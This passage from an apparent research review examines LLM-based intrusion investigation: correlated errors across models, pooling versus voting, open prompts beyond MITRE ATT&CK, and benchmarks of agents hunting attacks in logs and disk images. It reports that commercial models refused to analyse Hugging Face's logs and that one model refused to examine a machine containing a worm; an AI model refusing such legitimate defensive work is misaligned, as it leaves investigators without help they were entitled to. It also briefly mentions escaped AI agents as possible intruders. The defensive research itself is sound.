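| ReAct (each result guides the next search) | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency (majority vote of three ReAct runs) | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |
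| All five pooled | 26 | 11.6% | 143 |
| All five pooled, if errors were independent | about 9 | 4.1% | about 146 |

All five methods missed the same 26 attacks, nearly three times as many as expected if the methods succeeded or failed independently. Of those 26, 20 came from the scan of a WordPress site. All five also caught the same 32 attacks, compared with about four expected under independence. Some attacks were evidently easier than others for every method to catch.

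Pooling caught many more attacks, raising recall from 59.6% for the best single method to 88.4%, but it also collected every method's false alarms. These hardly overlapped, with the five methods raising 153 false alarms on 143 different alerts. The methods' misses overlapped more, and pooling can't recover an attack that every method missed. The pool's F1 was 0.70, below the 0.744 of Direct-Prompt alone. However, F1 weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, so a security team that fears missed attacks more might still prefer the pool.

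Self-Consistency, which takes a majority vote across three runs, missed 54.2% of attacks, slightly more than the 51.6% that a single ReAct run missed. The vote dropped any attack that only one of the three runs recognised, whereas pooling the runs' findings would have kept it. If three runs each miss 51.6% of attacks independently, a majority vote misses 52% and a pool misses 14%. The real runs probably shared many errors, so a pool would have missed more than 14%. Tsegai and colleagues don't report how many attacks at least one run caught.

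All five methods used GPT-4.1, so these results only show the effect of varying the procedure. AIDA, using the same model, caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five had missed. The model was therefore able to catch most of these attacks, and the five methods probably missed them because of practices they shared, such as treating an empty search as a reason to dismiss a possible attack.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

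Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

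Pairs of models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure, called CAPA, allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. CAPA removes this expected part:

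CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The measure calculates agreement from the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers by other models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In an ensemble, a model that sorts the pooled explanations might also favour the ones it would have proposed itself and discard those that only the other models contributed.

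The agreement rates that Kim and colleagues reported matter more for voting than for pooling. A pool fails if every model is wrong, whether or not they agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

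Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring comes closer to pooling. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter, so an applicant needed a high ranking from only one model to get an interview. If 20 employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but with the models about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct.

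### How often every model is wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) directly measures the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the coverage of the pooled answers, which is the upper limit on how often any vote or other rule for choosing among them can be right.

The error rates of pairs of models don't determine this share. Suppose that three models are each wrong half the time and that any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. At least two patterns of errors fit these figures. In the first, no model errs on a quarter of the questions, and each of the three possible pairs errs on a different quarter. In the second, all three models err on a quarter of the questions, and each model errs alone on a different quarter. Pooling the models' answers would include a correct one for every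 question in the first case, but for only 75% of them in the second.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted only 2.1%. The gap grew with the size of the pool, from nothing with two models to a factor of about 2.5 with all 67. Chen's explanation is that some problems defeat every model at once. If that happens with probability π, and otherwise each of m models fails independently with probability a, then:

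P(all fail) = π + (1 − π) × a^m

The second term shrinks towards zero as models are added, but π stays the same. With π at 5% and a at 40%, two models both fail 20% of the time, and five all fail 6% of the time. Adding more models lowers the failure rate by at most one more percentage point.

The form of the question also made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The number of questions that no model answered correctly was zero with the options and 10 without them. Some of this difference is luck, because when dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one will usually guess correctly. But an investigator gets no list of options, so the open-ended result is the better guide to how pooled explanations would fare. The multiple-choice tests of Kim, Goel and their colleagues gave models the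 possible answers, as did most trials of competing hypotheses.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Research on creative requests comes closer to the task of listing explanations, because the models have to produce their own ideas. These requests have no right answer, so the research measures similarity rather than error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They compared the responses using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Responses from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river, and a smaller group of responses called it a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may therefore be less diverse than its size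 suggests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the scores are high partly because the responses answer the same request. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and found that 20 to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond what the shared request accounts for. Neither study collected a matching set of human responses, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

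In a collection of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but there were also 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Pooling the responses would keep these rarer comparisons, while a vote would nearly always return the river. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once, so asking one model for several explanations may add more than asking several models for one each. The metaphors can't show whether the rarer ideas would include the true explanation of an intrusion.

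### Security tests with several model families

No published security study appears to pool hypotheses from different model families and check whether the true one is among them. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested how well five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta could find attacks in system logs across 51 scenarios. The models rarely raised the same false alarm. Only one or two models raised each of 350 false alarms, and four or more raised each of another 19. The paper suggests that an ensemble could reduce false alarms. Requiring several models to agree could do that, but pooling all the models' answers would keep nearly every false alarm.

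Anand and colleagues did not compare the attacks that the models missed, because a miss usually leaves no output to analyse. Their counts do limit how much pooling the models' results could have helped on one task, finding 19 occasions on which an intruder moved between machines. The five models found 7, 6, 3, 1 and 1 of them. Pooled, they would have found 18 if no two models found the same movement, and 7 if the weaker models only repeated what the best one had found.

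Voting again lowered recall in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), which combined GPT-4o-mini with a Google Gemma model and a Meta Llama model to detect critical threats. The majority vote was about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini alone (82.8% against 82.6%), but its recall was lower (70.8% against 79.2%). The paper describes the vote as having the best overall balance, but voting is a poor way to find attacks that only one model recognises.

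Studies of flawed program code differ on how much models complement each other. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), each model found some flaws that the others missed, and so did copies of the same model saved at different points in its training. But in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), which tested 14 models on repairing 56 flaws, there were only two flaws that just one model repaired. Unique successes are necessarily rarer with 14 models than with two or three, so this result mainly shows that removing most of the 14 would have lost few repairs.

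### The best case for an ensemble

The best approach is to pool explanations from models or methods that are about equally good and fail on different cases. Chen found that a majority vote among three models did worse on average than the best of the three, and 10 percentage points worse on a hard test, because the weaker models outvoted the strongest. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. The mixed group did better in all 60 ways of dividing the data that Chen tried, though on a test where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Weak members harm a pool less than a vote because they can't remove other members' explanations, but they can still fill the list with bad ones.

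Whether two models come from the same company is a poor predictor of how similar their errors will be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The study doesn't identify the cause, but the result favours combining a leading model with an open-weight one over adding another leading commercial model.

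The refusals Hugging Face got from commercial models are a practical reason for the same choice. If every model in an ensemble refuses to analyze a log, voting or pooling their answers cannot recover the evidence in it.

Choosing models that differ from each other can matter more than choosing the most accurate ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) illustrates this with one hand-picked question, which a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answers correctly. A group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same error. The paper also proves that choosing the most accurate models is best in a simple case where errors are independent, so the argument for diversity depends on how strongly the errors correlate.

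Giving the members different evidence may make their answers differ more than changing the model would. When Anand and colleagues gave the same models raw and condensed versions of the same logs, only one of 75 false alarms appeared in both. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) found that a model given raw program code raised more false alarms than models given diagrams of the code's structure, but often found flaws that they missed. Both studies presented the same material in different forms, but investigators could also give the members different records. In the cookie case, five models given only the company's login records would have no evidence of what happened on the employee's laptop. If one of them also had the laptop's records, it might detect the malicious program that copied the cookie.

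Members can also use different tools and search procedures, and the pooled results from ALERT-BENCH suggest that this is worthwhile even when they all run the same model. Each member should run its own searches, which AIDA's Adversary could not do, and should run them before it sees the others' conclusions.

The evidence for varying roles is weaker. AutoBnB-RAG's argumentative teams won no more games than the ordinary ones, but their members were all told to disagree. It might be more useful to assign one member to consider dishonest employees, another to consider authorised tests and a third to consider escaped AI agents, so that each looks for a kind of actor the others could overlook. Nobody appears to have tested this in an intrusion investigation.

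A varied panel of models may not be the best judge of the pooled list. In *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025), a search for scientific hypotheses, three copies of the strongest model guided the search better than a committee of three different models did. The final evaluator was itself a language model and may have favoured hypotheses that a similar model had selected. The result is still compatible with using different models to propose explanations and the strongest one to assess them, provided the assessor cannot delete an explanation just because only one model proposed it.

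An ensemble takes more work to follow up when its members produce different explanations than when they repeat each other. If each of five members produces two explanations that no other member produces, the investigation must test ten, instead of the two it would test if all five produced the same pair. At the rate of misleading evidence assumed earlier, about four times as many harmless alerts would then produce a false lead. A security team might therefore reserve an ensemble with varied members for alerts on its most important systems.

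## Prompts that look beyond the ATT&CK catalog

If every model in an ensemble has to answer with an ATT&CK identifier, pooling the answers can't produce an explanation that isn't in the catalog. A prompt can remove that restriction with almost no effort, and it can also get a model to generate explanations beyond its first few. The potential benefit depends partly on what ATT&CK leaves out.

### How a technique gets into the catalog

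According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, and MITRE updates it twice a year. An attack can change the catalog only after somebody notices it, works out what the intruder did and publishes an account. MITRE's staff then have to find, judge and write up the account, and they acknowledge that they can't get to everything. Strom and colleagues say that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

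MITRE accepts some weaker evidence. Strom and colleagues explain that it can count attacks known only from private reports, as long as the technique is publicly known. It can also list a technique that security researchers have published but no known attacker has used, if attackers seem likely to adopt it.

Waiting for the next ATT&CK release can take up to half a year. MITRE's *Version History* dates recent versions to 22 April 2025, 28 October 2025 and 28 April 2026, and the next one followed on 13 October 2026. During the Hugging Face intrusion in July, an investigator limited to ATT&CK would have used the April version. MITRE notes that the October release added techniques involving AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

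Other gaps are deliberate. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as "not an exhaustive enumeration of attack vectors against software" and refer readers to two other MITRE catalogs for those. They also leave out theoretical techniques that look too difficult or not useful enough to attackers, and misinformation campaigns, which don't depend on breaking into computer networks.

### Ransomware before 2019

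At first, ATT&CK mainly described intruders who steal information. It had no tactic for attackers who destroy data or hold it for ransom. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware encrypted files on computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. MITRE added the Impact tactic for such attacks in 2019. Strom and colleagues list the rise of targeted ransomware and disk-wiping attacks among the reasons for adding it.

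In the two years between, a model restricted to ATT&CK identifiers could have labelled some of the steps by which WannaCry spread, but not the encryption that did the damage. Security specialists already knew what ransomware was. When a behaviour is missing from the catalog but is common knowledge, the prompt only has to allow the model to mention it.

### New techniques and new identifiers

An attack can be new without involving a new technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a badly protected website. They decided against a separate entry because ATT&CK already lists exploiting a public-facing application, and SQL injection is one way to do that. When MITRE considers a new behaviour, it asks what the behaviour achieves, how attackers carry it out, and whether defenders would need different methods to detect or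 prevent it. If the answers match an existing entry, MITRE usually adds the behaviour there.

In the invented case of the copied session cookie, previously unseen malware would be a new procedure for a technique ATT&CK already lists. A prompt that led a model to suggest such malware could help the investigation, but the suggested behaviour would still be within ATT&CK.

Counting new ATT&CK identifiers is a poor way to count new attacker behaviour, because MITRE also adds identifiers for behaviour that is already known. The April 2026 release introduced a technique called Social Engineering, but according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), two of its sub-techniques are Impersonation and Email Spoofing, neither of which is new. The same release split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. A prompt containing an older copy of the list would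 have gone out of date that day, even though attackers' behaviour had not changed.

### Prompts that accept only catalog entries

In *CTI2TTP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had models read published reports about attacks and list the ATT&CK techniques they describe. The simplest prompt they used for comparison asks for only valid technique identifiers, and the required output has no field for anything else, so the model cannot report a behaviour that ATT&CK lacks. It may return an empty list, but it would do the same for a report that described no attack. A second comparison prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and has a field for each behaviour, but still requires an identifier for each one.

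Cheng and colleagues' system, CTI2TTP, works in four steps. A model first lists the attacker's actions in short sentences close to the report's wording. Software then finds the passage that supports each action. Next, a model proposes exactly five techniques for each action. Finally, a model compares each technique with the passage and with MITRE's definition, scores the match from 0 to 1, and keeps the techniques that score at least 0.7.

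Requiring exactly five candidates can force the model to propose techniques that don't fit. One attacker had used spoofed network addresses, and the model proposed Proxy, the technique of relaying traffic through another machine. The final check rejected it because the passage didn't mention relaying. But the system returns only techniques that pass, so an action whose five candidates all failed would disappear from the result. That is reasonable for labelling reports with ATT&CK techniques, but in an investigation the missing actions could be the most interesting ones.

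### Plain words first, identifiers afterwards

An open prompt keeps the first of those steps and changes the third. For the cookie case, it might read:

> Describe what could have produced this session, in plain words and without ATT&CK terms. Then give the closest ATT&CK technique for each description. If none fits, write "no match" and keep the description.

The table shows three answers that such a prompt could produce. They are invented, like the case.

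| Explanation in plain words | Closest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|
| Someone copied the session cookie from the employee's laptop and used it elsewhere | Steal Web Session Cookie |
| The employee gave an AI assistant access to her account, and it runs on a server abroad | No match |
| A fault in the login service gave her session to another user | No match |

The two explanations without a match would add to the candidate set, but ATT&CK lacks them because neither is attacker behaviour. Investigators would therefore have to sort the "no match" answers into harmless causes and attacks missing from the catalog.

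Cheng and colleagues' results give some reason to start with plain words. They tested 150 reports with GPT-4o. In this table, recall is the share of a report's techniques that the method found.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 50.7% | 69.9% |
| CTI2TTP | 95.5% | 82.2% |
| CTI2TTP without the list of actions | 76.3% | about 77% |
| CTI2TTP without the final check | about 79% | 55.6% |

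Listing the actions first raised recall by 19 percentage points. The full system's advantage was even larger for the 66 techniques that appeared in fewer than five reports: it found 83.1% of them on average, against 35.1% for the single prompt. (Removing a check should not by itself lower recall, as it did in the last row. That version dropped proposals in which the model had little confidence, so it may have lost some correct ones.)

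These figures show that a model overlooks fewer listed techniques when it describes events before labelling them. They don't measure whether it also overlooks fewer unlisted ones, because the experts who prepared the answers used only ATT&CK techniques. Testing that would require hiding some ATT&CK entries from the model and checking whether it still described the behaviour they cover.

A "no match" can also be wrong. CTI2TTP's final check rejected 24 correct pairings of a report with a technique. Five of the six models tested scored 6 to 29 F1 points higher with the four steps than with the single prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6 points lower, apparently because it accepted too many weak matches. With GPT-4o, the four steps cost about 23 cents and took 92 seconds per report, compared with one cent and 6 seconds for the single prompt.

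### Assuming that every listed explanation is false

Other prompts try to change which explanations a model thinks of. The simplest rules out the ones already on the list:

> Assume the employee is not travelling, no colleague has permission to use her account, and nobody has stolen her password. Give five other explanations for the session. For each, name a record that would support it and one that would count against it.

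In Bayesian terms, this prompt temporarily sets the probability of the listed explanations to zero and asks the model to divide the remaining probability among specific unlisted ones. The model can't answer by rewording the explanation it rated most likely, and the request for records gives investigators something to search for.

The assumption that the listed explanations are all wrong must apply only while the model is generating new ones. If the residual was 2%, one of the listed explanations is true in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases all five new ones are wrong. Investigators should therefore add the new explanations to the list, rather than replace the old ones, and score them all against the same evidence.

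No published experiment appears to test this instruction in intrusion investigations. The medical test by Handler and colleagues is only indirectly relevant, because it measured whether models would reject the listed answers themselves, while this prompt rules them out in advance. The prompt could lead a model to invent a far-fetched explanation when the ordinary one is true.

### Working back from the attacker's goal

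A model can also start from what an attacker might want:

> Suppose someone wanted to read this employee's email without learning her password. Work backwards from that goal through the steps it would take. Which of those steps could have produced the records we have? Do not limit yourself to ATT&CK.

Strom and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help. They consider tactics relatively stable because attackers' goals rarely change, while new ways of reaching those goals keep appearing. In the cookie case, an attacker who wants to read the email needs an open session, and could copy one from the laptop, take over the laptop or trick the login service into issuing a new one. By starting from the attacker's goal, a model can reach the cookie explanation even if it would not have listed it straight away.

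But the catalog can also lack goals, as it did before Impact was added. The Hugging Face investigators would have needed to think of an unusual goal for an intruder, which was to understand how a test was scored. The prompt also presupposes an attacker, so it would not produce the AI assistant or the faulty login service as explanations. Investigators would also need to check the proposed steps against a map of the network, as AgentSOC does.

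There is little direct evidence for this method, either from Heuer's similar exercise, thinking backwards, or from the tests of ProvAgent.

### Asking for unlikely explanations

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested their prompt much more thoroughly in *Verbalized Sampling*, although not on intrusions. They designed it to counter mode collapse, a model's tendency to give the same few answers every time. In an example from a presentation of another method, *SimpleStrat*, a model chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors.

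Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the human ratings that developers use in training. Raters prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that were equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Among answers of equal merit, training on such ratings has this effect:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

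Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

Suppose a model originally answers "stolen password" 60% of the time, "travelling" 30% and "copied cookie" 10%, and that γ is 2. Squaring the three figures and rescaling them gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chance that ten separate requests produce the cookie explanation at least once falls from 65% to about 20%.

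Verbalized Sampling asks for several answers at once, each with a probability. One version asks only for unlikely answers:

> Give five explanations for this session, each with its probability. Choose only explanations with a probability below 0.10.

The probabilities of five such explanations add up to less than 0.5, so the prompt leaves more than half for everything else. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that asking for probabilities produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking for one answer at a time. Lowering the limit on the probabilities increased the variety further, and more capable models benefited more.

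Variety in poems and jokes helps an investigation only if some of the added answers are right. The most relevant test used 40 questions, such as "Name a US state", that each had at least 20 correct answers. When the models gave 100 answers per question, they named more of the different correct answers if they also gave probabilities, and nearly all their answers were still correct.

A plain request for a list may do nearly as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many answers. The table shows the share of known answers that models found when allowed up to 100 answers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the request.

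| Model and place of the instruction | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, in the request | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, in the request | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, in the system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but GPT-4o did best with a plain list. Human ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues are also mixed. On a scale from 1 to 4, the variety of jokes rose from 1.83 for single requests to 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities, so the list accounted for nearly all the gain. For poems, most of the gain came from the probabilities. A security team could reasonably begin by asking for a plain list of moderate length, because Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls when a single request asks for a very large number of answers.

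The probabilities a model states are a poor guide to what happened. When Claude 4 Sonnet assigned probabilities to US states, they closely followed how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. Probabilities for attacks would similarly follow how often people write about each attack, which may have little to do with how often it explains a particular alert. Models also don't reliably turn such probabilities into varied answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Investigators should therefore ask for the whole list in one answer and use the evidence to rank it.

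None of these tests was structured like an intrusion, which usually has one true explanation among many plausible ones. Naming a thirtieth US state takes only memory and is easy to check, but a thirtieth explanation for an alert is much more likely to be wrong, and somebody has to search the logs to check it.

### Roberts's separate calls

Instead of changing what a model looks for, a developer can change when it starts judging. Roberts, a security instructor, built a tool that runs the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in stages and presented it in a 2025 talk, *LLM SATs FTW*. One call to a model lists the hypotheses. A second set of calls produces evidence for and against each, and a third set scores the hypotheses against the evidence. The tool then writes the results to a spreadsheet for a person to review. The first call for the cookie case might be:

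> List eight explanations for this session that differ in who acted or why. Include at least two in which nobody attacked. Do not judge how likely they are.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a page in mattdot's notes, adds that the tool scores each hypothesis against each item of evidence separately, from −5 to +5, and then adds up the scores. Eight hypotheses with six items of evidence each require 1 + 8 + 48 = 57 calls. The page warns against doing everything in a single prompt, arguing that writing the hypotheses influences how the model then weighs the evidence. This is plausible, but the page offers no measurements.

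Roberts tried the tool on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, hidden code planted in a widely used compression program. He reports no accuracy figures. CTI2TTP also separates proposing from checking, and its better results give the design some support, but only for reading finished reports.

Two features would need to change for an intrusion investigation. The model writes the evidence itself, but an investigator needs evidence from telemetry. Summing positive and negative scores also lets support for a hypothesis cancel out evidence against it, contrary to Heuer's method.

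The mattdot page describes a second tool that feeds earlier hypotheses back into later calls and lets people add their own. This could help the tool avoid repeating itself, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the combined number of hypotheses and items of evidence. The tool therefore suits short lists better than the long ones an open prompt can produce.

How a prompt describes the incident matters as much as the number of calls. Roberts tested another of his tools, which writes questions for an investigation, on "a ransomware attack on a hospital". The questions he shows ask who carried out the ransomware attack and why the hospital was a target. They all presuppose that ransomware was involved and that somebody chose the hospital. A prompt that begins with "an employee's stolen account" would exclude other explanations in the same way, even without mentioning ATT&CK.

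### What the catalog does better

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language, which is useful when several models work on the same investigation. One model might write "session hijacking", another "cookie theft" and a third "reuse of a stolen token". Matching all three to the same entry shows that they are one explanation, which investigators need to test only once. Shared identifiers also let teams compare cases. In Jiang and colleagues' review of ATT&CK research, threat intelligence was the most common subject, with 30% of the papers.

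Listed techniques are also easier to check. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies for the 706 techniques and sub-techniques that concern company networks. If an explanation has no entry, an investigator has to work out which records would reveal it, and the company may not keep them. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks that spread through software packages and found that even the best single source of logs revealed fewer than 40% of the steps. Combining two well-chosen sources revealed about 1.6 times as many. Missing records affect listed techniques too, but investigators have less idea where else to look when an explanation is unfamiliar.

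A closed list also prevents a model from making up techniques, and official definitions give a checker something to compare a claim with. Without its final check, CTI2TTP's precision fell from 82% to 56%, but that check also used the passage from the report, so the definitions may account for only part of the difference. Restricting a model to valid identifiers is not enough to make its answers true. The simplest comparison prompt had this restriction, and its precision was only 63%.

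An investigation can keep most of these advantages by matching explanations to ATT&CK after the model has written them. When an explanation has a match, the investigation can use the catalog's advice on what to search for. Unmatched explanations stay on the list in plain words if the model can name a record that would count against them.

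## Tests of finding attacks without a list

An open prompt lets a model report an attack that ATT&CK lacks, but this is of little use if the model can't find such attacks. The closest tests of this ability are benchmarks from 2026 that give agents the records of an attack without naming the attacker's techniques. Agents have to do more in these than in ALERT-BENCH, where they only close or escalate an alert. But the 2026 benchmarks are built from known techniques, so an agent could get a perfect score without finding anything new.

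### Raw Windows logs

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets the most open task. An agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and, without any guiding questions, must write queries to find the exact times of the malicious events. The attacks are 106 recorded procedures from a public collection, covering 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. A simulator combines the recordings into campaigns, shifts their times and disguises names and other identifying details, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a recording from its training data.

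Five models attempted 26 campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found every event in any run. To pass, a model needed a recall of at least 50% on every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues consider the minimum for working unsupervised. Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 reached it on none.

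Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work and has also run the benchmark on a wider group of 11 models. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2 among them, and Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives some of the results. With up to 50 queries per run, Opus 4.6 again came first, finding 4.49% of the events at an average cost of $17.98. GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19.

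These percentages probably understate how well the models noticed attacks. One attack procedure can leave many log entries, and an agent must flag each of them. Simbian also gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.46 for "coverage", a different measure from whether the true explanation is on the list. Black Hat MEA doesn't explain how the score is calculated, but it is ten times higher, so it presumably gives credit for partly detected attacks. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

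The scores don't show why the agents missed so much. An agent may never have thought of an attack, may have searched for it with the wrong query, or may have seen its traces and judged them harmless. Stopping too early was at least part of the problem, because some models believed they had finished before they had used all 50 queries.

### Ten compromised machines

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on copied disks from ten machines on which the researchers had staged complete attacks, using 21 ATT&CK techniques in all. The models also received alerts from a security product, but only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions had triggered one. The rest had left changed files or settings that a model could find only by examining the disk. Three language models then scored the resulting reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

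Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest detection score, 79.0%, but this covers only nine of the ten machines because it refused every request to investigate the tenth, which contained a worm. Commercial models had similarly refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs. On average, the models scored 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and addresses, but only 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder keep access after a restart or a clean-up. The table gives examples from five of the machines.

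| How the attacker got in | Most models found | Most models missed or skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a login password | The program mining cryptocurrency, and the password guessing | A command in a shell start-up file |
| Exposed Redis database | An added login key | Weak settings elsewhere on the machine |
| Exposed Docker service | The mining program and a command in a shell start-up file | A full search for other persistence mechanisms |
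| Flaw in Log4j | A web shell and the mining program | An added login key and a login script |
| Flaw in Shiro | Two web shells | A backdoor in the database |

Models missed techniques on some machines that they found on others, so ignorance of the techniques doesn't explain these misses. Most models found an added login key on the Redis machine, where the attacker had used it to get in. Only the GPT models found one on the Log4j machine, where the attacker had added it just as a way to get back in. Most models found a command in a start-up file on the Docker machine but missed one on the machine with the guessed password. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents follow the trail from the alerts instead of examining the whole machine.

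An agent that knows about added login keys might still not have considered one in a particular case, or might have considered one but not checked the right file. The results can't show which happened, because the scorers read only the finished reports and gave no credit for checks an agent didn't mention.

The researchers also gave some models a written routine that was based on how experts investigate and did not reveal what was on any machine. With it, Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, so the model could evidently recognise much of the evidence once it searched systematically. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on the Shiro machine and 11 on the Docker machine. Wang and colleagues suspect that some traces there fell outside the routine's categories and that the model stopped looking once it had worked through those categories. If they are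 right, even a good checklist can make an investigator less likely to find evidence it doesn't cover.

### When a model sees every log line

AuditBench, the benchmark by Anand and colleagues, divides the logs into portions that fit in a model's working memory and shows the model every portion, so the model doesn't have to search. A miss therefore means the model failed to recognise an attack it was shown, unless the evidence was split between two portions.

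The models missed many attacks, although the prompts had defined the behaviour to look for. With condensed logs, even the best of them missed half of the intruders' moves between machines. The log format also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro found four of five persistence mechanisms in condensed logs and all five in the raw logs of the same attacks.

Each model rated activity as low, medium or high suspicion, and only a high rating counted as finding an attack. When Anand and colleagues also counted medium ratings, the number of attacks found often stayed the same while false alarms rose. So the models had usually rated the missed attacks low or not mentioned them.

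*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) found a similar weakness when three models read reports on the behaviour of malicious software and listed the ATT&CK techniques involved. The answer key for 21 of the reports included masquerading, in which an attacker disguises something malicious as something ordinary, and all three models missed it. The paper concludes that models have learned the techniques but have trouble judging whether a report's evidence supports listing them.

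APTInvestBench, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from SecRespond's), comes closest to separating the reasons for a miss. For each of the attacker's actions, the researchers check whether the logs contain enough evidence, whether the agent's searches returned it, and whether the agent cited it. Of every 100 actions with enough evidence in the logs, the agents on average retrieved enough for about 44 and cited enough for only 25. Incomplete searches therefore account for about 56 of the 75 misses. In the other 19, the agents retrieved enough evidence but did not cite enough of it.

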